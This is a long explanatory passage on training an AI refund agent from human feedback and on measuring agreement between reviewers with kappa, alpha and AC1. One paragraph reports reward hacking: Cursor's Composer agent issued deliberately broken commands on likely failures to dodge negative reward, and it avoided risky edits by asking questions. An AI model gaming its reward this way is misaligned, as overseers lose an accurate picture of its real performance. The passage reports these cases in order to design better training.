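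Bare verdicts can still be useful in large numbers. One way to use them is to train a second model to predict the verdict, then train the first model to produce outputs with a high predicted chance of approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this at Meta with the heart emojis that people can add to a chatbot's messages. About 0.1% of messages received a heart, and all the others counted as negative examples, including those that people liked but didn't react to. In a live test, the version trained hardest for hearts got 28% more of them than the baseline.

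That version also became less helpful by the company's other measures. Optimising too much for hearts led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and the prediction model sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart after a refusal. A shop that trained its agent on customers' reactions would probably make it reluctant to refuse refunds. Staff approvals are a better signal here, provided staff follow the refund rules.

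### Products trained on acceptances

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) is the clearest first-hand account of training a product on accept and reject decisions. Cursor makes an AI code editor whose Tab model suggests the next change while a developer types. Developers press the Tab key to accept a suggestion, and Cursor trains the model on whether they do. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

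In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model maximizes its reward by making suggestions only above that threshold. The production version also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code. The same method works for any threshold *t*, with a reward of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one. A shop could therefore train its agent to pass a case to staff whenever it estimated that the chance of approval was below *t*.

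Training then follows the policy gradient, which is the average of

*R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here *s* is the state of the code, *a* is the model's action, *R* is the reward and ∇ is the direction of change in the model's weights that most increases the quantity after it. Training makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The average is correct only if the current model produced the suggestions, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions and collecting fresh responses. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A shop with a few hundred refunds a week couldn't train this way, and would do better to learn as much as possible from each edit.

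The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If developers gave it the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, they accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They benefited mainly from having fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

Acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) finds that it depends on the developer's habits and the project as well as the code. The software can also add noise. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method in which the editor reports a rejection if the developer hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds, even if they just stopped to think.

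According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for acceptance, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code. Early reinforcement learning for the newer model instead produced long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

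Cursor later applied its method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version every five hours. In live comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but the two measures reflect what users want more closely than clicks on "accept" do.

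Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the record. The team had been discarding cases in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because there was no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as failures and the second by changing the reward. If the shop left out of training every case in which its refund agent asked for another photograph, the agent could similarly learn to ask for one when it was likely to make the wrong decision.

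Dong and colleagues instead trained a code completion model at Tencent Cloud on what developers finally wrote. Their system saves the code before and after the cursor when it makes each suggestion. When the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system takes the code now between those two saved sections as the correct completion, and a language model trims it to the length of one suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

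This approach gets a usable answer from a rejection, because a developer who ignores the suggestion usually then writes the correct code. The shop could do the same with the kettle return. The reviewer rejected the proposal without giving a better answer, but a colleague paid the full refund three days later. If the log links that payment to the rejected proposal, the shop can use the case as an example of a correct proposal.

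### Edits based on facts the model didn't have

Dong and colleagues treat the user's final version as correct, and see it as an advantage that people add knowledge the model lacked. In the clinical notes Jeong and colleagues studied, such additions are the main problem, because a model trained on them learns to make up details.

The study's estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain such additions is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes from the 30,000 encounters, which took place at several US institutions between 2023 and 2026. One of the researchers then checked a random 20 encounters by hand and judged 80% of the flags correct, and 0.57 × 0.80 gives 45.6%. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be from about 33% to 52%. It could also be higher, because the calculation doesn't account for unsupported edits that the model missed. Even 33% would be a serious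 problem for anyone training on raw edits.

To sort the edits, Jeong and colleagues break each revised note into the smallest changes that have a single reason behind them. They classify each change in three ways:

- **Clinical or non-clinical.** A clinical edit changes the medical content. It may correct an error, add something missing, cut something inessential, make a statement more specific or change how certain it sounds. A non-clinical edit changes only wording or layout.
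- **Grounded or ungrounded.** This applies to clinical edits. A grounded edit has support in the model's inputs, and an ungrounded edit relies on information or judgement from elsewhere.
- **Global or personal.** Most clinicians would make a global edit, while a personal edit reflects one clinician's preferences.

In the refund example, the surcharge correction is grounded and global. The partial refund for the lamp is ungrounded because it was based on an unrecorded phone call. The change from "Dear customer" to "Hi there" is personal.

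The real notes were private, so the researchers built a partly artificial dataset from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small models, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, used the earlier notes from up to 5,821 hospital admissions to draft a summary of each stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft in place of a clinician, first to match the content of the summary a real clinician had written for that patient, and then to match its style. Nurse practitioners judged all 25 sampled edits reasonable.

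GPT-5.5 also tagged the edits, and the researchers used the tags to undo unwanted changes while keeping the rest of the revised summary. One filter removed ungrounded edits, and a stricter one removed personal edits as well. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train each small model on the raw or filtered summaries.

The table shows results for two of the models. The overlap score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model's medical terms match those in the clinician's summary. The accuracy score, from 1 to 5, measures whether the input notes support what the model wrote.

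| Model and training data | Overlap with clinician | Accuracy against inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (4 billion), no training | 0.230 | 2.32 |
| Gemma, raw edits | 0.359 | 2.14 |
| Gemma, ungrounded edits removed | 0.355 | 3.16 |
| Qwen (7 billion), no training | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| Qwen, raw edits | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| Qwen, ungrounded edits removed | 0.371 | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits made the summaries look more like a clinician's but less faithful to the patient's notes. The third model, Llama, showed the same pattern, with overlap rising from 0.290 to 0.363 and accuracy falling from 2.92 to 1.95. A team that only compared outputs with human-written summaries would have seen a clear improvement and might have released a model that invents medical details.

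Removing the ungrounded edits kept nearly all the gain in overlap. For Qwen, the researchers also tried removing only 30%, 50% and 75% of them, and accuracy rose at every step while overlap barely changed. So the ungrounded edits caused most of the harm and added little to overlap, and even an imperfect filter is worth using.

Nurse practitioners compared outputs for ten admissions and reached similar conclusions. They found the untrained model better grounded than the one trained on raw edits in eight cases. The model trained without ungrounded edits was at least as well grounded as the untrained one in nine. That number fell to six when personal edits were also removed, so the stricter filter had no clear benefit.

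That may be because personal edits are hard to identify. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts 75% of the time on whether an edit was clinical and 75% to 80% of the time on whether it was grounded. It agreed with them only 52% of the time on whether an edit was global or personal, which is about what chance would produce, since the sample was split almost evenly between the two. The experts also agreed with each other less often on that question, with all three giving the same answer for 64% of edits, compared with 84% on whether an edit was clinical. On groundedness, experts were unanimous for 63% to 65% of the statements they judged.

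The simulated edits are probably heavier than real ones. They lengthened Qwen's drafts in the training set from an average of 107 words to 305, and few busy clinicians would triple the length of a note. These heavy additions may exaggerate both the benefit and the harm of training on raw edits. Some edits may also count as ungrounded only because the public database lacks a note that the clinician had. GPT-5.5 both made the edits and filtered them, which could make the filter look better than it is. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 as the filter instead, it still undid much of the harm, but Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85.

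The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, but the other two methods would probably have the same problem. Preference learning would teach the model that a letter with an unsupported detail is better than one without it, and a cost model would give lower scores to drafts that leave the detail out. The shop can filter its edits more easily than a hospital with a collection of old edits, because the shop's reviewers record a reason code with each change.

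Dong and colleagues are still right that a model can learn some things missing from its inputs. The hidden preferences in the experiments by Misra and colleagues were missing from the inputs, but the model could learn them from repeated edits because they applied to every article of the same type. A phone call about one lamp gives the agent no information about the next customer. If the shop's staff always offer a replacement before a refund, and nobody has written that down, the agent could learn it from their edits. Adding the rule to the agent's instructions would be quicker, and later edits that enforce it would then be grounded.

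## How is agreement between reviewers measured?

These training methods all assume that the reviewer's version is better than the agent's. If a colleague would have left the letter alone, the agent may be learning one person's habits rather than the shop's refund rules. The shop can measure how often reviewers disagree by having two people judge the same proposals without seeing each other's verdicts. The agreement rate is harder to interpret than to calculate, because two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they read the proposals.

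### Four measures from one table

Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 200 refund proposals.

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The two reviewers give the same verdict on 180 of the 200 proposals, so raw agreement is 90%. But if each had approved a random 90% without reading, both would have approved 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would have rejected 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would have agreed on 82% by chance.

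Many agreement coefficients correct for luck with the same formula:

(*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

Here *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes *A*ₑ directly. It depends on a model of how reviewers would give verdicts by chance, and the coefficients differ in the model they use.

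**Cohen's kappa** (1960) defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their own approval rate but gave verdicts independently of the other. That is the 82% above, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement (here 10%) and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, calculates *D*ₑ by pooling all the verdicts. The pool here contains 360 approvals and 40 rejections, so two verdicts drawn at random without replacement differ with probability 2 × 360 × 40 / (400 × 399), or 18.05%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.1805, or about 0.45. It also works with more than two reviewers and with missing verdicts, so it suits a shop where different pairs of staff handle different cases.

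Because kappa uses separate rates for each reviewer, it can rise even when one reviewer is much stricter than the other. If A had approved and B had rejected in all 20 splits, B would have rejected 30 proposals and A only 10. Alpha would be unchanged, but kappa would rise slightly, to 0.46.

**AC1**, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, assumes that reviewers are certain about some cases and in effect toss a coin on the rest (Gwet 2008, *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*). Chance agreement can happen only where at least one reviewer tosses a coin, and half of those cases end in agreement. Since nobody can tell which verdicts were coin tosses, Gwet estimates their share as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average approval rate. The estimate is 1 when verdicts split evenly, as coin tosses would, and close to 0 when nearly all of them fall on one side.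 In the table it is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, so chance agreement is half that, 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.88.

On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, a kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Someone who applied the scale to all three coefficients could describe agreement on the same 200 cases as either, depending on the coefficient.

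### Why kappa falls when reviewers approve nearly everything

Suppose two reviewers each judge 95% of defective proposals and 95% of sound ones correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, whatever the agent's defect rate. Their kappa, however, depends heavily on the defect rate. If *q* is each reviewer's accuracy and *d* is the defect rate, a formula that Gwet derives reduces to

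κ = (2*q* − 1)² *d*(1 − *d*) / [(2*q* − 1)² *d*(1 − *d*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]

As *d* approaches zero, so does kappa.

| Defect rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 28% |

A review queue is normally near the bottom of this table, because few organisations would deploy an agent that got half its cases wrong. They also hope the defect rate will fall further. Kappa can therefore drop from one quarter to the next because the agent has improved, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

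*BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, is an extreme real case. Two raters each endorsed 95.0% of the pairs they checked and gave the same verdict on 90.4%. Independent raters with those rates would have agreed on 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to 0.029. AC1 was 0.894. The paper attributes the low kappa to the skew but does not claim high chance-corrected agreement, and it keeps a pair only if both raters endorsed it. This rule is sensible because the figures imply that both raters rejected only about 0.2% of pairs.

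### Does AC1 correct a flaw or hide one?

Kappa's critics call this behaviour a paradox. Gwet gives an example with 125 cases in which two raters both say "yes" to 118 and disagree on the other 7. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly negative. Gwet considers this absurd and would expect such raters to have high reliability. AC1 for the same ratings is 0.94.

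But the two raters said "no" seven times in total, and never about the same case. If "no" meant "this refund is wrong", their answers would be no evidence that they could recognise a wrong refund.

Vach and Gerke (2023) make the main case against AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2π(1 − π), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is also the rate at which two independent raters who each approve a share π of cases would *disagree*. This rate shrinks as verdicts become more lopsided, so for a given level of raw agreement, AC1 rises while kappa falls. If two reviewers each approve 90% of cases and never reject the same one, they agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is then −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Two reviewers who each rejected a random tenth of the queue without reading it would have an AC1 of 0.78.

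In AC1's favor, Gwet shows that it comes closer than kappa to the true reliability when a trait is very common or very rare. Vach and Gerke reply that this is unsurprising, because Gwet defined "true reliability" within AC1's own model, in which reviewers are either certain of a verdict or choose at random. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less than kappa from sample to sample. That lower variation is an advantage in small samples, but only for someone who wants to measure what AC1 measures.

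For a review queue, the objections seem stronger. Suppose 10% of outputs are defective and two reviewers work independently, each catching half the defective outputs and rejecting 2% of the sound ones, as in the earlier example. They agree 91% of the time, and AC1 is 0.90 even though each reviewer misses half the defects. Kappa is 0.33. If one reviewer instead rejects 5% of proposals and the other approves everything unread, kappa is exactly 0 and AC1 is 0.95. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, reports kappas of 0.000 where one annotator always chose the dominant answer. It treats AC1 as the better guide and describes the annotators as consistently reliable. Most of the answers in that study may well have been right, but in a refund queue, rubber-stamping would produce the same pattern.

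An AI rater can also miss many cases and still have a high AC1. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) compared an AI classifier with expert labels and called the AC1 of 0.843 outstanding. Kappa was 0.618, and the classifier found only 15 of the 29 papers that the experts had assigned to one class.

Kappa isn't a measure of detection either. It combines how rare the defects are with how well reviewers find them, and the number alone doesn't separate the two. Reporting agreement on rejections by itself is more direct:

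2 × (both reject) / (A's rejections + B's rejections)

In the worked table this is 20 / 40, or 50%, so if one reviewer rejected a proposal, there is an even chance that the other did too. For approvals the figure is 340 / 360, or 94%. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, recommend both figures to doctors, who want to know how likely a colleague is to reach the same answer.

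Measuring agreement on the rarer verdict can change which reviewer looks better. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* compared two raters with a senior one on 1,170 decisions about whether a particular reason for a catheter applied to a patient. The second rater agreed with the senior rater more often overall (94.0% against 91.2%) and had a higher kappa (0.71 against 0.63). But the first rater endorsed 82% of the small minority of reasons that the senior rater endorsed, while the second endorsed only 75%.

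### Two studies of expert judgement from 2026

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. People wrote some of the reviews, and AI systems wrote the others. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, then how significant it was and whether it had sufficient evidence. A second scientist independently judged each of the 908 criticisms from 27 of the papers. The scientists received written guidelines but no training session.

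The published counts are detailed enough to work out how often both scientists called a criticism incorrect, which the paper doesn't report.

| Is the criticism correct? | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms judged twice | 568 | 340 |
| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Both said "incorrect" | 11 | 25 |
| Only one said "incorrect" | 87 | 42 |
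| Agreement on "incorrect" | 20% | 54% |

Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure, describe agreement on correctness as almost perfect, and attribute the low kappas to skew. But skew explains almost none of the gap between the kappas of 0.12 and 0.47, since "incorrect" made up similar shares of the verdicts in the two columns (10% and 14%). The scientists were much better at agreeing on which of the AI's criticisms were wrong than on which of the human ones were, a difference that raw agreement and AC1 barely show.

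Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which told scientists to choose "not correct" if they had even slight doubt. Some people doubt more readily than others, so a single "incorrect" on a human-written criticism is a poor label, though an average over many of these verdicts may be fairly stable.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) asked reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields to judge 40 data analyses written by AI agents. Three reviewers read a structured summary of each analysis, without knowing that an AI had written it, and decided whether the analysis contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the result. On average they passed 69% of the analyses, and their agreement, measured by AC1, was only 0.30.

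That AC1 implies raw agreement of about 60%, if the reviewers had similar pass rates. Reviewers who passed 69% of analyses at random would agree on 57%, so kappa would be about 0.06. The sample is small, but agreement is low by any of these measures. The shop should expect higher agreement, because whether a return arrived within 30 days is far less open to opinion than whether a statistical method is acceptable.

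### What to report

The table of four counts is the most useful thing to publish, because a reader can calculate every other figure from it. A report should also give raw agreement, each reviewer's rejection rate, agreement on rejections, and kappa or alpha with an interval. It can include AC1 for comparison with other studies that use it, but never alone or with the Landis and Koch labels, which Vach and Gerke say should apply only to kappa. As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary even for kappa, and how much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for.

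A report for the worked example could read: "Two reviewers independently judged 200 randomly chosen proposals. Each rejected 20, and both rejected 10. They agreed on 90% of all verdicts and 50% of rejections. Kappa was 0.44 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.65)."

If both reviewers approve everything, raw agreement is 100%, AC1 is 1 and kappa is 0 divided by 0. *Whose Safety?* (2026) correctly reports kappa as undefined for a group of papers that all had the same label. Some software prints 0 or 1 instead. For the shop, the accurate entry is "undefined, no rejections", because the sample doesn't show whether the reviewers can agree on a defect.

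### Which cases to review twice

The simplest way to choose cases for a second review is to sample the whole queue at random. The software should pick the cases before the first reviewer sees them, or at least without regard to the verdict. If staff send only their difficult cases to a colleague, agreement will look too low. If the shop checks only rejections, it will never find a proposal that the first reviewer approved and the second would have rejected.

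The second reviewer should work from the stored copy of the inputs that the first reviewer saw. Otherwise the two may give different verdicts even if they apply the rules identically.

A random sample contains few rejections, so the shop may sample extra ones and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the first reviewer has approved 1,800 proposals and rejected 200. A colleague judges 90 of the approvals and rejects 5 of them, then judges 100 of the rejections and rejects 50. The two reviewers agree on 135 of the 190 sampled cases, or 71%. To correct for the extra rejections, the shop counts each sampled approval as 20 proposals and each sampled rejection as 2. This gives 1,700 joint approvals, 100 joint rejections and 200 disagreements, so agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.44, as before.

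With the extra rejections, the margin of error for kappa is about 0.15, compared with about 0.21 for a random sample of the same size. The improvement is modest because the estimate still depends on those 5 approvals that the second reviewer would have rejected. The shop can calculate an interval for a sample like this with the method in *Whose Safety?*, which redraws the cases at random within each group 2,000 times and recalculates the coefficient each time.

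### How many cases are enough?

For a plain random sample, a standard formula from Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) gives the uncertainty in kappa. With the proportions in the worked table, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 2.9 / √*n*, where *n* is the number of cases that two people judge.

| Cases judged twice | Expected joint rejections | 95% interval for kappa | 95% interval for agreement on rejections |
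|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.04 to 0.85 | 20% to 80% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.24 to 0.65 | 32% to 68% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.35 to 0.54 | 42% to 58% |

With 50 cases, the shop would learn almost nothing about agreement, and the formula is unreliable with so few rejections. With 200, it could rule out chance-level agreement but couldn't distinguish mediocre agreement from fairly good agreement. It would need about 830 cases to get within 0.1 of the true kappa. At two minutes a case, that would take a second reviewer about 28 hours, which could be spread over several months if the rules stay the same.

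The interval is narrower when verdicts are more evenly spread. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, had two people rate the relevance of 280 papers from one to three stars. Their kappa was 0.31, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.39. That margin is less than half of what the shop would get from 280 refunds.

Published sample sizes can mislead for the same reason. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of hip and knee prosthesis scans, got its figure of 59 cases from a published table. That figure was for testing whether kappa differs from 0.50, which can take far fewer cases than estimating kappa precisely. With 59 refunds, the shop's margin of error would be 0.38.

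Related cases also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If one customer sends 20 claims about the same broken dinner set, two reviewers who read the rule differently may disagree 20 times over a single point. The redrawing method should then pick whole customers at random, not individual claims.

### Severity scores, refund amounts and free text

Agreement measures for approve-or-reject decisions treat every disagreement as equally large. That is wrong for a severity field with the values "none", "minor" and "serious", because "minor" and "serious" are closer together than "none" and "serious".

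Krippendorff's alpha weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two answers. In Krippendorff's example, four people rate 12 items on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated as category names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced quantities. A ratio version suits refund amounts because it treats $5 versus $10 as the same disagreement as $50 versus $100.

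Kappa also has a weighted form, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC2, the weighted form of AC1. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored how easily people could obtain and run various models, and their scores never differed by more than one level. Weighted kappa and AC2 were both 0.912, and plain kappa was lower. Weighting is reasonable there, but it can hide an important disagreement if a single level separates "pay" from "don't pay". The shop should choose the weights before it sees the results.

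Agreement on edits needs to be measured separately for each part of a proposal. If two reviewers edit the same proposal, the shop can compare their refund decisions with kappa or alpha and the amounts with the ratio version of alpha. Agreement on the letters is harder to measure because two people can word the same correction differently.

One option is to compare the faults each reviewer found in the draft. Ordinary kappa doesn't work for this because it requires a count of the times both reviewers found nothing wrong, and there is no way to count the faults a letter doesn't have. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, by Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, solves this by assuming that the number of possible findings is very large. As that number grows, kappa approaches the formula given above for agreement on rejections. If one reviewer marks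 four faults, the other marks three, and two of the faults are marked by both, agreement is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3), or 57%.

Measured agreement between free-text reviews depends heavily on how closely two remarks must match to count as describing the same fault, so an agreement figure means little without the matching rule. Kim and colleagues used a language model to match criticisms of the same paper by different human reviewers. About 44% of one reviewer's criticisms concerned a part of the paper that another reviewer had also criticised, but only 26% made the same point about it.

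### One reviewer's consistency over time

Agreement between two reviewers doesn't show whether either of them would give the same verdict on the same case next month. The prosthesis study compared three readers with one another and also compared each reader's first reading with their second.

Some study designs mix differences between raters with changes in what they are rating. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) used interviews with 67 patients about personality disorders. Each patient had two interviews, four to six weeks apart, and the raters took part in either the first or the second. If two diagnoses differed, the cause could have been the rater or a change in what the patient said. The shop can avoid this problem because a stored refund case doesn't change.

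To test whether a reviewer is consistent, the shop can put old cases back in their queue after a month or two, once the reviewer has probably forgotten them. The reviewer sees the original inputs and refund rules but not the earlier verdict. These repeats belong in a separate table, since two verdicts from one person aren't evidence of agreement between people.

Comparing reviewers' agreement with each other to their agreement with their own earlier verdicts helps explain why they differ. Two people who understand the rules the same way and make equally many random slips will agree with each other about as often as each agrees with themselves. If the shop's reviewers repeat their own verdicts 97% of the time but agree with each other only 90% of the time, they probably interpret some rules differently, and a reviewer alignment session, where staff compare verdicts and amend the rules, could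 help. If both figures are 90%, the likelier causes are haste or rules too vague for anyone to apply the same way twice.

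## How consistent must reviewers be for each use?

The two reviewers in the worked table had a kappa of 0.44, which may be enough agreement for training the refund agent but far too little for deciding whether the agent still needs supervision. The popular published cut-offs, which many people use to decide how much agreement is enough, come from research with other purposes.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

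The scale on which 0.44 counts as "moderate" comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They wanted consistent words for describing results. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patient records into four classes by how likely multiple sclerosis was.

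On the 149 records from Winnipeg, the two neurologists chose the same class 43% of the time. Kappa was 0.21, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. That label seems too generous, since one neurologist classed 56% of these patients as certain cases and the other only 30%. The labels describe the size of kappa, and Landis and Koch didn't test whether data in any of the ranges were good enough for a particular use.

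The 0.800 cut-off has a slightly better basis. Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) traces it to a comment in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Content analysts often code two features of a text and look for a correlation between them. Krippendorff remarked that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in 1996, assuming that kappa and alpha were similar enough for it to apply to both.

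The 2004 edition of the textbook, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, calls the lower figure of 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit" where tentative conclusions are acceptable. The same edition describes even 0.800 as "a pretty low standard". By 2019, according to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, Krippendorff advised basing the cut-off on how the results will be used and making it stricter if a mistake could endanger someone's life.

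People still use the agreement thresholds loosely. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites Landis and Koch for the convention that an alpha above 60% is moderate, but Landis and Koch call that range "substantial", and their scale is for kappa. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues do warn against dogmatic interpretations.

A fixed cut-off also allows less disagreement in queues where rejections are rare. An alpha of 0.8 means that reviewers disagree a fifth as often as they would by chance. If half of all verdicts are rejections, chance disagreement is 50%, so reviewers can disagree on 10% of cases. If 5% are rejections, chance disagreement is 9.5%, so they can disagree on only 1.9%.

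### Reviewers can agree and still be wrong

Suppose 5% of the agent's proposals are defective, and each reviewer catches 60% of the defective proposals and wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones. Two reviewers judge the same 10,000 proposals and make mistakes independently, so one reviewer's mistake on a proposal makes the other's no more or less likely.

Both reviewers catch 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the defects and both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. They split on the remaining 48%. On sound proposals, both wrongly reject 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%, both approve 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09%, and they split on 5.82%. Rounded to whole cases, that gives:

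| | Both reject | One rejects | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 defective proposals | 180 | 240 | 80 |
| 9,500 sound proposals | 9 | 553 | 8,939 |

The two reviewers agree on 180 + 80 + 9 + 8,939 = 9,208 of the 10,000 proposals, or about 92%. Each reviewer rejects 300 defective proposals and 285 sound ones, 5.85% of the total, so chance agreement is 0.0585² + 0.9415², or 89.0%. Kappa is (0.921 − 0.890) / (1 − 0.890), about 0.28. Of each reviewer's 585 rejections, 285 (49%) are of sound proposals.

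An engineer who trained on one reviewer's rejections would therefore teach the agent to avoid nearly as many good proposals as bad ones. Raw agreement of 92% doesn't reveal this. The low kappa suggests a problem, but doesn't show whether reviewers are rejecting good proposals or only missing defects. Two reviewers who caught only 29% of defects but never rejected a good proposal would also have a kappa of 0.28.

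If each case has one right answer, at least one reviewer is wrong whenever two disagree. Two reviewers who differ on 8% of cases therefore have an average error rate of at least 4%. Their actual error rate could be much higher, because they may also make the same mistakes. If everyone at the shop wrongly believes that the express surcharge is refundable, they will agree on those refunds and get all of them wrong.

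Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, therefore ranks agreement as weaker evidence than accuracy, which requires a trusted standard to compare with. Researchers rely on agreement anyway because they seldom have such a standard. Krippendorff (1992), in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis*, argues that observers can never check their data against a reality independent of observation, so they can measure only reproducibility. The shop has a standard to check against because it wrote the refund rules. It can plant errors that break a known rule and count how many its reviewers catch.

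### How much random error can training tolerate?

Training can tolerate a surprising amount of label noise if the errors are random. Let *y* be +1 for a sound proposal and −1 for a defective one. If reviewers record the opposite of the right answer with probability *r*, regardless of the case, the average recorded label is

(1 − *r*) × *y* + *r* × (−*y*) = (1 − 2*r*) × *y*

With 10% of labels flipped, the signal shrinks to 80% of its original size but keeps the same direction. The random scatter around the average doesn't shrink with it, so the shop needs about 1 / (1 − 2*r*)² times as many cases to learn the same thing equally well, where *r* is the fraction of labels flipped. When half the proposals are defective, kappa between two such reviewers is (1 − 2*r*)², so this multiple equals 1 divided by kappa.

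| Labels flipped | Signal left | Cases needed | Kappa, if half are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times as many | 0.81 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times | 0.64 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 0.36 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times | 0.16 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

Data with reviewer agreement that Landis and Koch would call "fair" can train a good model if there is about three times as much of it. The extra data is often better value than paying two people to check every label.

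*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard theory. It allows different flip rates for the two kinds of case, which a review queue needs. In the running example, reviewers label 40% of defective proposals "sound" and 3% of sound ones "defective". The remaining signal is 1 − 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.57, which is also the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate.

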